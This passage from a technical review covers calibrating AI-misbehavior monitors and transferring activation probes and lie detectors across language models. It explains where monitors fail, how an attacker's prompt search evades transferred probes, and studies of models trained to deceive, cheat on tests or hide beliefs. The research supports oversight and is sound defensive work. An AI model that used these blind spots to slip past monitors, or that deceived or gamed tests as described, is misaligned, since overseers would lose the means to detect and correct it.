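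If a study reports only a transferred AUROC of 0.92, its detector could match any row of this table. To know whether the detector would work in practice, a reader also needs its false positive rate and catch rate on the new model, at a threshold the researchers chose without looking at the test labels.

Real detectors show similar gaps even without a change of model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested a probe on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that read tool results containing planted malicious instructions. The probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the instructions with an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of 38 bad cases. Part of the reason is that the AUROC scored single attempts, while the alarm threshold applied to tasks with ten attempts each, and a task was flagged if any one attempt set off the alarm.

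The more attempts or steps a monitor checks, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that if a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 23% of harmless five-step runs, 40% of ten-step runs and 64% of 20-step runs. A new model that works in longer runs would therefore set off more false alarms even if its scores on individual steps looked the same as the old model's.

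A small drop in AUROC can also hide a larger drop in how many cases a detector catches at a low false positive rate. Across Duan's model updates, the median AUROC of probes for high-stakes situations fell by 0.014, but the median share of cases they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

### Resetting the threshold on harmless traffic

A developer can often correct for a shift in scores without any labeled examples of misbehavior, by running the detector on harmless transcripts from the new model and setting the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. In the example with higher scores, this moves the threshold from 2.33 to 3.33 and returns the detector to 1% false alarms and a 37% catch rate.

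Statisticians call this method Neyman-Pearson classification. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes a procedure that uses harmless cases held out from training to pick the lowest threshold that keeps the probability of exceeding the false alarm limit below a chosen level, such as 5%.

To set a threshold, a developer needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) independent harmless cases, where α is the limit on the false-alarm rate and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. A 5% limit and a 5% risk require 59 cases. With fewer, even a threshold set at the highest harmless score would have more than a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. At the same risk, a 1% limit requires 299 cases. One test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so its monitor set no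 threshold.

The harmless cases also have to resemble real traffic from the new model. *Beyond AUROC* set thresholds for 5% false alarms on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then tested them on prompts from real users. One detector's false alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on the same small number of real prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. A badly chosen threshold can also make a detector miss misbehavior. For one model in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, a stricter threshold cut true positives from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

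The cases must be harmless as well. Suppose the new model cheats in 14% of its runs, as R1-Zero did, and the developer treats all its traffic as harmless. With the bell curves above, the threshold that flags 1% of this traffic is about 3.5, and the catch rate falls from 37% to about 7%. If the model cheats in only 0.1% of runs, the mistake hardly matters. So the method needs no examples of misbehavior, but someone may still have to check that the traffic is harmless.

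Resetting the threshold does not change how the detector ranks cases, which determines what it can repair:

| Cause | Effect of resetting the threshold |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Restores the false positive rate, and also the catch rate if bad cases still outrank harmless ones as before |
| Prevalence shift | Changes little, because the two rates were already correct; the share of alarms that are real still depends on how common misbehavior is |
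| Concept shift | Restores the false positive rate, but the detector still looks for the wrong evidence |
| Different coordinates | Restores the false positive rate, but a probe that ranks at random catches only as large a share of bad cases as it flags of harmless ones |
| Absent trace | Restores the false positive rate, but there is still little or nothing to detect |

A transferred probe can have the correct false alarm rate and still miss most unsafe prompts. Alpman and Altun's best transferred probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts after a reset. Others had about the same false alarm rate but caught only 51%, 18% and 6%. Random scores would have caught 5%.

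The ranking can also fail for only some kinds of bad case. *Beyond AUROC* reset a detector's threshold on real prompts and tested it on jailbreaks that add a strange string of text to a harmful request. On Llama-3, the detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for these attacks but caught only 0.2% of them. On Llama-2, it caught 11% at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, so a slightly looser threshold would have caught the rest, which harmless traffic alone could not have revealed.

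Monitors and judges that answer only yes or no give the developer no score on which to set a threshold, but they still have an implicit one. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested language models that check reasoning for errors. When the conversation already included an earlier round of finding and fixing an error, the models raised fewer false alarms and caught slightly fewer real errors, but they were not detectably better at telling correct reasoning from errors. A developer who wants to move such a threshold has to change the prompt or ask the model for a probability.

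Some failures leave the scores of harmless traffic unchanged. In the bell-curve example, suppose the new model's harmless scores stay at N(0,1) but its misbehavior produces a weaker signal, so bad cases follow N(1,1). Resetting the threshold leaves it at 2.33, and reviewers still see about 1,000 alarms a day, but the catch rate has dropped from 37% to 9%. Only labeled misbehavior from the new model would reveal the drop. Fifty examples would probably be enough, since the detector should catch about 18 of them if it still works and about 5 if it doesn't.

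## Moving activation probes from one model to another

An activation probe needs translation before it can work on another model, because models differ in width, depth and what each activation represents. To see how this can be done, suppose two models have only two activations each, and model B's activations are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B. A probe trained on A has weights (1, 0), so its score is just the first activation. Two fixed example texts, called anchors, produce activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) in A, and therefore (0, 2) and (−2, 0) in B.

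| Case | Position in A | Probe score in A | Position in B | Probe score in B | Angle to anchor 1, both models | Angle to anchor 2, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | (3, 1) | 3 | (−1, 3) | −1 | 18° | 72° |
| Harmless | (1, −2) | 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 63° | 153° |

The bad case scores higher than the harmless one in model A but lower in model B. The angles are the same in both, because rotating all the points together doesn't change the angle between any two of them. A probe that flags every case within 40 degrees of anchor 1 would work on both models.

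We can either train the probe on the angles or work out the rotation from the anchors and rotate the probe by the same amount. In this example, the rotation turns the probe from (1, 0) into (0, 1), which gives the two cases scores of 3 and 1 in B, as in A. Real models don't differ by an exact rotation, so we need experiments to find out how well either method works.

### Angles to shared examples

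Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues introduced the first method, relative representations, in 2023 and used it to move classifiers and other components between separately trained networks. Bakker and Louizos applied it to probes that predict a language model's behavior and extended it to cover all of a model's layers at once.

Their procedure starts with 300 or 600 anchor prompts from the task's training data. Both models read every anchor, and the developer saves the activations. For a new case x, the activations from all layers go end to end into one long vector g(x), which for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 numbers. The case's coordinate for anchor aᵢ is the angle between the two vectors:

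rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

Each case is now represented by 300 or 600 angles, the same number for every model regardless of its width or depth. The developer trains an ordinary linear probe on the source model's angles and applies it unchanged to the target's. The anchors have to be run through the target once, but nobody has to label its outputs. Using all layers also means the developer doesn't have to guess which layers correspond between the two models.

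Within one model, probes lose little accuracy when activations are converted to angles. For detecting unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts, a native probe scored 0.965 on raw activations and 0.949 on angles. For predicting whether a math solution would be correct, scores were higher on angles (0.818) than on raw activations (0.779).

Bakker and Louizos ran the transfer tests on their six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, using each in turn as the target. For the math task they used a separate pool of four models, because several of the six solved too few problems. The table gives the average over all sources, then the result for one source chosen for each target. They chose the source whose probe worked best on the other source models, so the choice used no labels from the target.

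| What the probe predicts | Native | Transferred, average source | Transferred, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reply (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| The correct answer (TruthfulQA, two options) | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| The correct answer (MMLU, two options) | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| The model's own answer (TruthfulQA, two options) | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.983 |
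| Whether a math solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

With a chosen source model, the transferred probes kept on average 85% of their above-chance AUROC for safety, 88% for math, 91% for correct answers and 99% for the model's own answers. The losses were larger at a practical threshold. At a 10% false positive rate, native probes caught 82% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails and transferred probes caught 64%. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 66% and 53%.

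### Where the angles fail

Llama-3.2-3B caused most of the drop on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It picked the right answer 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on it, although its own probe still worked well. Across all the question sets, probes transferred better to target models that answered more questions correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

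The same asymmetry appears between models of different sizes. Probes for correct MMLU answers transfer poorly to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, where even a probe trained on that model finds only a weak signal. But a probe trained on the small model scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the large model itself. Developers mostly move from weaker models to stronger ones, the direction in which probes transfer better.

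Probes do not always transfer well to a stronger model, though. Bakker and Louizos also tried their safety probes on three newer models from outside the pool. On BeaverTails, transferred probes scored 0.792 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.630 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B, while native probes scored between 0.85 and 0.95. The estimates are rough because these models gave so few unsafe replies, but a gap this large is unlikely to be all noise.

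Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other, so a test in one direction is weak evidence about the reverse. On BeaverTails, a probe from Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.829 on Mistral-7B, but a probe from Mistral-7B scored 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral was the worst source in the pool and one of the best targets.

Bakker and Louizos found that models arrange the anchors somewhat similarly, but that the degree of similarity hardly predicts how well a probe will transfer. In one experiment, they hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors across models using only the distances between them. They recovered 21% of the matches, compared with 0.16% by chance. The correlations between similarity and transfer were mostly between 0.15 and 0.27, with one near zero on Toxic-chat. Without labeled examples from the target model, a developer therefore can't reliably predict which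 transfers will fail.

### Probes after a model update

Bakker and Louizos also tested whether angles help a probe keep working after its own model is updated, repeating part of Duan's experiment. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that look unsafe. Then they fine-tuned both models on 256 or 512 examples, half of them refusals, without changing the probes.

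| Probe | AUROC lost, Qwen2.5-3B | AUROC lost, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, one layer | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.048 to 0.081 |
| Angles, one layer | 0.040 to 0.074 | 0.065 to 0.130 |
| Angles, six layers combined | 0.033 to 0.042 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

Using angles from a single layer made results worse on the larger model, so the angles alone can't explain the improvement. Combining layers seems to matter more, perhaps because a small update changes some layers much more than others. Compressing Qwen2.5-3B to lower precision, without changing it in any other way, damaged ordinary probes mostly in one layer.

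### Rotating one model onto another

Alpman and Altun took the second approach, using orthogonal Procrustes. This statistical method from the 1960s finds the rotation that brings two sets of matched points as close together as possible. Here the matched points are two models' activations for the same sentences.

First, both models read 600 neutral sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension collection based on Wikipedia. The developer subtracts each model's average activation, which leaves aᵢ and bᵢ for sentence i in models A and B, and then looks for the matrix R that minimizes

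Σᵢ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The condition allows R to turn or reflect the points but not to stretch them. The exact solution comes from summing the products bᵢaᵢᵀ into a matrix M and factoring it as M = U S Vᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S is a stretch. Dropping the stretch gives R = U Vᵀ. If the models have different widths, or if there are fewer sentences than activations, R preserves lengths and angles only within the directions the sentences cover. Six hundred sentences cover at most 599 directions, and R discards any part of a probe outside them.

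The transferred probe is the old probe's weights multiplied by R. The developer computes it once, and after that it needs no more memory or time than a native probe: 7 KB and about 0.001 milliseconds per prompt. The all-layer angles need 148 MB of stored anchors and about 7 milliseconds per prompt.

The six models had 4 to 12 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, giving 30 ordered pairs. Each probe used activations from one layer, 60% of the way through the model, at the last token of the prompt, so it scored the prompt before the model wrote anything. The table covers the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models. It compares probes trained by difference of means, which subtracts one group's average activation from the other's, with probes trained by logistic regression, the standard method for fitting weights that separate two groups.

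| What the probe predicts | Native, difference of means | Transferred, difference of means | Transferred, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Unsafe prompt, not a safe look-alike (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| True statement (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| Hard math problem (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 |

The other 18 pairs, which involve Llama or OLMo, had similar results. On the safety and math tasks, difference-of-means probes kept between 94% and 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC after transfer. On TruthfulQA, they kept 86% of the native difference-of-means probe's above-chance AUROC, but 74% of the native logistic regression probe's, which is higher on that task.

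Alpman and Altun also averaged the rotated probes from several families. This closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap on the three tasks with a meaningful gap, again without target labels. Most of the benefit came from adding a second family.

### Why the simplest probes travel best

Logistic regression usually looks for the most reliable clue in the source model, even if that clue is tiny. Suppose bad cases exceed harmless ones by 2 on one activation and by 0.2 on another, and the standard deviations within each group are 2 and 0.1. The second activation is the better clue, because its small difference is two standard deviations wide. The best weights for the source divide each difference by its variance:

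w = (2/4, 0.2/0.01) = (0.5, 20)

Nearly all the weight goes on the second activation. The difference of means instead gives weights of (2, 0.2), so it relies mostly on the first. Suppose the translation to a new model preserves the first activation but turns the second into noise.

| Weights | AUROC on the source | AUROC on the target |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 20), tuned to the source | 0.94 | 0.62 |
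| (2, 0.2), difference of means | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A probe tuned to its source model scores higher on that model but lower after transfer to another. Alpman and Altun found this trade-off in real models by gradually replacing the tuned probe's measured variances with a single average. On TruthfulQA, the last step lowered the score on the source model from 0.931 to 0.873 and raised the score after transfer from 0.813 to 0.824. Developers normally tune a probe for accuracy on the source model, so they would stop before that step.

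They also checked the two assumptions in the example. For every pair of models and every task, high-variance activation directions lined up better across models than low-variance ones. The low-variance weights were also already partly noise. When the researchers fitted a heavily tuned probe to each half of the training data, the two probes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine below 0.2 (1 would mean the same direction). For the difference of means, the cosine was between 0.78 and 0.97.

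More training data doesn't necessarily help a probe transfer. On TruthfulQA, with the amount of tuning held fixed, going from 30 source examples to 300 raised the native score from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred score from 0.72 to 0.62, because the extra data made the probe more specific to the source model.

Bakker and Louizos saw something similar when they shortened the wording of their trivia prompts. Native probes lost 0.081 on average, while transferred probes lost only 0.011. They tentatively suggest that the best native probes depend on features specific to one model and one prompt style, and that transferred probes never benefited from those features.

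In one exception to the rule, logistic regression transferred better. Alpman and Altun trained probes on one collection of prompt injections (instructions planted to hijack a model) and tested them on another, where logistic regression scored 0.835 against 0.781.

### Why a closer fit made transfer worse

A Procrustes rotation can't stretch or bend the activation space. Alpman and Altun tried five more flexible maps, including ridge regression and small neural networks. All five reproduced one model's activations from the other's more accurately on the anchor sentences, but they gave worse probes than the rotation did.

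With 20,000 anchor sentences, ridge regression explained 66% of the variation in held-out activations, while Procrustes with one overall scale factor explained 41%. The transferred probes still averaged lower with ridge (0.870) than with Procrustes (0.891), so a shortage of anchors wasn't the reason for the difference.

About 97% of the variation in neutral text lies in the strongest quarter of the directions, so a map that minimizes its total error can reproduce the rest poorly. Ridge regression kept 88% of the signal in the strongest quarter and 12% in the weakest. Probes need some of the signal it lost. For hard math problems, 40% of the native probe's squared weight lies outside the strongest quarter, and for true statements about 20% does. A rotation treats all directions alike, so it can't neglect the ones along which neutral text varies little.

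As a result, a developer can't choose a translation by how well it fits ordinary text. A translated probe can also work without closely matching the native one. On the math task, the rotated probe had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the native probe, yet it kept 95% of the performance. Many directions in a model apparently separate hard problems from easy ones.

### A less favorable replication

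Alpman and Altun rebuilt the all-layer angle method and ran it on their own 30 pairs. The native probes had AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.98 depending on the task, so the reconstruction appears sound. After transfer, the angle method's median AUROC over the four tasks was 0.712, compared with 0.820 for Procrustes with the same kind of logistic probe and 0.878 for Procrustes with the difference of means. The angle method kept 52% of its above-chance AUROC, far below the 85% or more reported in the original paper.

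Part of the loss came from joining the layers without rescaling them. Some models have much larger activations in certain layers, so those layers dominate the angles. Rescaling every layer to the same length raised the median to 0.735.

The difference in anchors probably explains more. Bakker and Louizos drew theirs from the task, so a safety probe measured angles to other risky prompts. The replication used neutral Wikipedia sentences, and two harmful requests may have similar angles to those. Anchor choice mattered for Procrustes too. On the prompt injection test, switching from Wikipedia sentences to a mix of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised the difference-of-means probe's score from 0.781 to 0.887, and using unlabeled prompts from the task's own domain raised it to 0.914. The replication also averaged over all sources, while the original's best figures come from a chosen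 source.

Procrustes is the better method when only neutral text is available, and it takes far less compute. Nobody has run both methods on the same models with anchors from the task, so it is not known which works better in that case.

### Properties of the prompt and behavior of the model

The labels in the Procrustes results so far all describe the prompt or statement that the model is reading. Alpman and Altun also tested a label that depends on the model's behavior, namely whether it changes its answer to agree with an opinion the user has stated. Transfer was much weaker for this label. Scores fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes and from 0.78 to 0.71 for difference-of-means probes. The test used only 32 claims and four models.

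The study split the loss into two parts. It first scored the source probe on the source model against the target's labels instead of the source's. Because the probe had not moved, any drop came from the two models giving in on different prompts. It then moved the probe to the target. The further drop, called direction loss, came from the translation.

| Prompts | Probe | Total loss | Due to different labels | Due to direction |
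|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Difference of means | 0.074 | 31% | 69% |
| All 300 | Logistic | 0.198 | 64% | 36% |
| Those that push both models away from their usual answer | Difference of means | 0.115 | 98% | 2% |
| Those that push both models away from their usual answer | Logistic | 0.380 | 51% | 49% |

The shares for all 300 prompts are imprecise, and the label part for the difference-of-means probe could be zero. The second group is more informative, because a model can only give in where the user disagrees with it. In that group, the difference-of-means probe transferred with almost no loss, but it detected where the source model tends to give in, and a better translation can't change that.

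From this, Alpman and Altun conclude that transfer works for labels that depend on the input and degrades for labels that depend on the model's behavior. Bakker and Louizos's safety task is a good test of that claim. Each model wrote its own replies, and a separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labeled them. The same BeaverTails prompts produced unsafe replies 12% of the time from Mistral-7B and 2% of the time from Qwen2.5-3B, so these labels depend on the model's behavior. Yet the transferred probes kept about 85% of their above-chance AUROC.

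The two results differ in which tokens the probe uses. The safety probe averages activations over the tokens of the reply, so the unsafe text is already there. The model also processes its own reply as input, so in that sense the label is a property of the input after all. The sycophancy probe uses only activations from the prompt and has to predict a choice the model hasn't made yet.

That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the other tasks also predicts a coming choice. At the last token of a TruthfulQA question, transferred probes predicted which option the target model was about to pick with an AUROC of 0.983. The models were right only 69% of the time, so a probe that tracked the correct answer would have scored about 0.69. These probes were tracking each model's own decision. The likely difference is that choosing A or B depends only on the next token, while sycophancy is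 a comparison between two answers, one given with the user's opinion in the prompt and one without. The activations from a single run may contain information about only one of those answers.

The math task is an intermediate case. Whether a model will solve a problem depends on the model, but hard problems are hard for most models, so a probe that detects difficulty would transfer well without detecting anything specific to the target model. Reliance on difficulty could explain why the probe failed on GPT-OSS-20B, if different problems are hard for that model, but differences in architecture could also be the cause.

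"Behavior" is therefore too broad a category. A probe that recognizes a deleted test in code the agent has just written resembles the safety task, so there is reason to expect it to transfer. But a probe that predicts from the instructions alone whether an agent will cheat resembles the sycophancy task. Neither paper tested cheating agents. Probes for deception are a harder case because the text may look innocent, and a separate literature covers them.

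### Transfer or retraining

One way to put a value on transfer is to ask how many labeled examples from the target a native probe needs before it does equally well. Alpman and Altun answered this for their four tasks:

| Task | Target labels that match one transferred probe | Target labels that match an average over families |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 4 or fewer | 6 |
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 19 | more than 64 |
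| True statements (TruthfulQA) | 21 | 27 |
| Hard math problems (MATH-500) | 57 | more than 64 |

These numbers are rough. Another run gave 6, 28, 13 and 53 for the first column. Either way, someone could label that many prompts in an afternoon.

Collecting as many bad examples would take more work if the misbehavior were rare. The four tasks have roughly equal numbers of good and bad examples, so 20 labeled examples include about ten bad ones. Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in 0.9% of runs under a neutral prompt, and at that rate, collecting ten bad examples would take about 1,100 runs. A transferred probe would be valuable if it saved this work.

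Unfortunately, probes transfer most reliably when labels for the new model are easiest to get. Labels that describe a prompt still apply to the new model, so a developer who has kept the old prompts can train a probe directly on the new model's activations. When labels describe what the old model did, some will be wrong for the new model, and a transferred probe inherits those errors. Alpman and Altun conclude that behavioral tasks still need labels from the target model.

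The two approaches can be combined by adjusting the transferred probe with up to 16 target labels. The adjusted probe beat both the native probe and the original transferred probe by a useful margin on only one of the four tasks. On TruthfulQA, it scored 0.834, against 0.817 for the native probe and 0.822 for the transferred one.

A developer could also train a small classifier on the prompts' text instead of the model's activations. On a set of harmful requests worded differently from the training data, two such classifiers scored 0.76, while the transferred probe scored 0.95. The activations evidently contain more of the meaning than these small classifiers could extract from the text, but both were far less capable than the language models that serve as text monitors.

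### Training a new probe on another model's text

When examples of the new model's own misbehavior are scarce, a developer can compromise between transfer and full retraining. The developer runs an older model's labeled replies through the new model and trains a new detector on the resulting activations. This avoids having to translate between the two models' activations, but the detector learns from text the new model wouldn't have written.

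Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM3-8B, a model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their detector first sorts each token's activations into one of 800 recurring patterns. A small recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary, then takes in the activations and the patterns. It gives one score for the finished reply and another for the risk so far. The second score combines the network's estimate qᵢ for each token:

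Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ)

Two tokens with estimates of 0.1 and 0.2 give a risk of 0.28. The risk can only rise, and a developer can stop the reply when the risk passes a threshold.

The comparison detector was Kelp, an earlier system that also reads activations during generation. The researchers rebuilt Kelp themselves, and some of their results differ from the published ones. The table shows F1 scores on finished replies from S-Eval, a safety test set. F1 combines the share of harmful replies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

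| Model under watch | Author of the training replies | TRACE | Kelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.933 | 0.900 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.824 |
| Qwen3-8B | InternLM3-8B | 0.933 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.966 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.952 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM3-8B | 0.944 | 0.605 |
| InternLM3-8B | InternLM3-8B | 0.925 | 0.906 |
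| InternLM3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.893 |

TRACE lost little when it learned from another model's replies, at most 0.038 here and at most 0.054 when the running risk was the score. Kelp lost almost nothing in some combinations and a great deal in others. Both detectors learned from the same replies and read the same layer, so the text alone doesn't determine the size of the loss.

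Kelp's worst result may be partly a threshold problem. Kelp scores a finished reply at its last token, and with InternLM's text this reached only 0.605 on Llama. When Garg and colleagues used the highest score anywhere in the reply instead, the same detector reached 0.866. It still gave harmful text high scores, but often not at the end. The cross-model results all use a fixed threshold of 0.5, and without an AUROC it's hard to tell how much a new threshold would improve them.

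Harmful replies are again a favorable case, because a recipe for a weapon is harmful regardless of which model wrote it. A transcript of one model giving in to a user is less useful for training a probe on another model that would not have given in, because the second model would be processing a concession it never made.

### Long inputs and attackers

A probe that transfers to a new model must also work on the inputs users send. Kramár and colleagues, working on Gemini, found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones even when the model stayed the same. Scoring each input by its highest-scoring tokens instead of the average solved much of this problem, but handling jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations also required more varied training data.

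Long documents were a problem for the rotated probes too. Alpman and Altun trained probes on short prompts and tested them on 300 documents of about 4,000 tokens, some with planted instructions. Transferred probes scored between 0.72 and 0.76, and native probes scored 0.77, so transfer added little to the loss that native probes already had. A simple classifier based on word counts, trained on full-length documents, scored 0.84.

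Deliberate evasion hurt transferred probes more than native ones. In a simulated attack, the attacker could try 20 endings for a malicious prompt and keep whichever best avoided the probe. At a 1% false positive rate, a native probe still caught 83% of the attacks. The transferred probe caught 50%, or 64% when it combined four layers.

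## Whether deception leaves the same trace in every model

The argument that a single lie detector could work on every model has three premises:

1. A model that lies holds the truth while stating something else.
2. This conflict leaves a trace in the model's activations or in its later answers.
3. The trace has the same form in every model.

Even if deception left the same trace in every model, one detector could work on all of them only if that trace were also the same for every kind of lie, including a false sales pitch, a denial of dangerous knowledge and a deliberately failed test.

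### Whether the model holds the truth

Researchers usually count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. To check, they ask the same question under a neutral prompt and keep only the questions the model answers correctly. This works well for trivia, but less well for model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to misbehave.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might still believe that it is blue, but it might instead have come to believe the claim or have learned to make it by reflex. In the last two cases the model isn't lying, so it is correct for a detector not to flag it.

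Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and looked for signs of their hidden beliefs. One organism believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine forms. On unfamiliar tasks like this, the gender organisms built on the older Qwen model acted on their hidden belief in 60% of cases, and those built on the newer one did so in 78%.

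Role-play makes belief harder to define. A model playing a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat, and it isn't obvious whether the character's belief or the model's should count. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) call this a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, since the user receives the same falsehood either way.

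A model could also be dangerous without lying. If it sincerely holds a harmful view and states it, a lie detector has no internal conflict to find. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) notes that the evidence for a shared trace of misalignment comes specifically from models with such a conflict.

### What a lie changes inside a model

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to separate lying from simply being wrong. Nyoma trained GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model, to answer questions correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and to answer wrongly when it did. A second copy learned only the wrong answers, so its training gave it no true answer to suppress. Nyoma then compared the models' residual rank:

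RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Each σ measures how strongly the activations vary along one direction, ordered from strongest to weakest. A high residual rank means that the eight strongest directions leave out much of the variation. In the smaller of two GPT-2 models, residual rank averaged 0.165 for triggered lies, 0.077 for the copy that had learned only wrong answers, and 0.076 for honest answers.

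However, the trigger also made the lying prompts longer, and residual rank rises with length. To control for this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until they were as long as the lying ones. The padding raised the honest prompts' residual rank from 0.160 to 0.179, but the lies still averaged 0.238, and all 20 scored above their honest counterparts. So length doesn't explain the whole difference, at least in that model.

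Native probes, which are trained and tested on the same kind of deception, provide broader evidence of a trace. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained one for each of ten datasets, and nine scored at least 0.993. Some of that accuracy may come from the topic or format of the examples, but the scores make it unlikely that most lies leave no trace in activations.

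The trace seems to be much weaker before the model lies than while it is lying. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied lies that Llama-3.1-70B told without being instructed to. A probe on the reply tokens scored 0.981, while one on the last prompt token scored 0.604.

Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, had similar trouble with three methods for predicting harmful actions, each on a different model family:

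- On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they found a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned copy from the original model. But it never crossed its alarm threshold in 143 audited contexts, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe reply that the researchers had begun for it.
- On Llama-3.1-8B, probes recognized the subject of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best predictor of what the model would do next scored 0.801. That predictor was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject gave no benefit on another in five of six combinations.
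- On Gemma-3-27B, they tested directions for emotions in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. Two versions of the scenario with the same opening produced indistinguishable activations until the first difference in the text. When the researchers pushed the activations along unrelated directions, such as cats or weather, the effect of emotions looked less special.

A monitor that has to stop an action before it happens therefore can't rely on the scores that probes get on finished lies.

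### A lie detector trained on GPT-3.5

The best-known evidence for a shared trace comes from a detector that doesn't use activations. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a model 48 unrelated yes-or-no questions after it had made a suspect statement. Some questions were about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), some were factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and others had no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They reset the conversation after each question so the answers couldn't influence one another.

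Pacchiardi and colleagues coded the answers to the 48 yes-or-no questions as ones and zeros, then used logistic regression to estimate the probability that the statement was a lie. They trained this detector on 1,792 true and false answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and used the same weights for every model they tested. They could do this because yes-or-no answers have the same format in every model.

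| What changed | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Alpaca-7B, told to lie | 0.88 |
| New model | Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.80 |
| New model, trained to lie | GPT-3, four versions | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| New model, trained to lie | LLaMA-30B, four versions | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| New model, trained to lie | LLaMA-7B, five versions | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| New kind of lie | GPT-3.5 lying to reach a goal, such as a sale | 0.76 |
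| New kind of lie | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |

The transfer to new models was surprisingly good, and Pacchiardi and colleagues could not fully explain it. The exception was a LLaMA-7B version that scored 0.46, while four others scored 0.87 or higher. All five started from the same model and differed only in their fine-tuning. Using the probabilities behind each yes or no answer raised the detection score for agreeing with users from 0.42 to 0.74, so some of the signal was too weak to change the answers themselves.

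The detector may be picking up an inclination to keep lying. Its scores correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It raised false alarms when a prompt told the model to lie but the model hadn't yet done so, and it missed lies when the model was told to be truthful from then on. The detector could therefore miss a single strategic lie from an otherwise honest model.

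### Three model families and a problem with prompt length

Nyoma tested whether the internal trace of deception also carries over between models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, which has a Llama-like design, each gave honest answers and role-played lies about 24 facts. The probes used relative representations, which describe each text by its similarity to shared anchor texts. Probes trained on one model and applied to another scored between 0.87 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.933.

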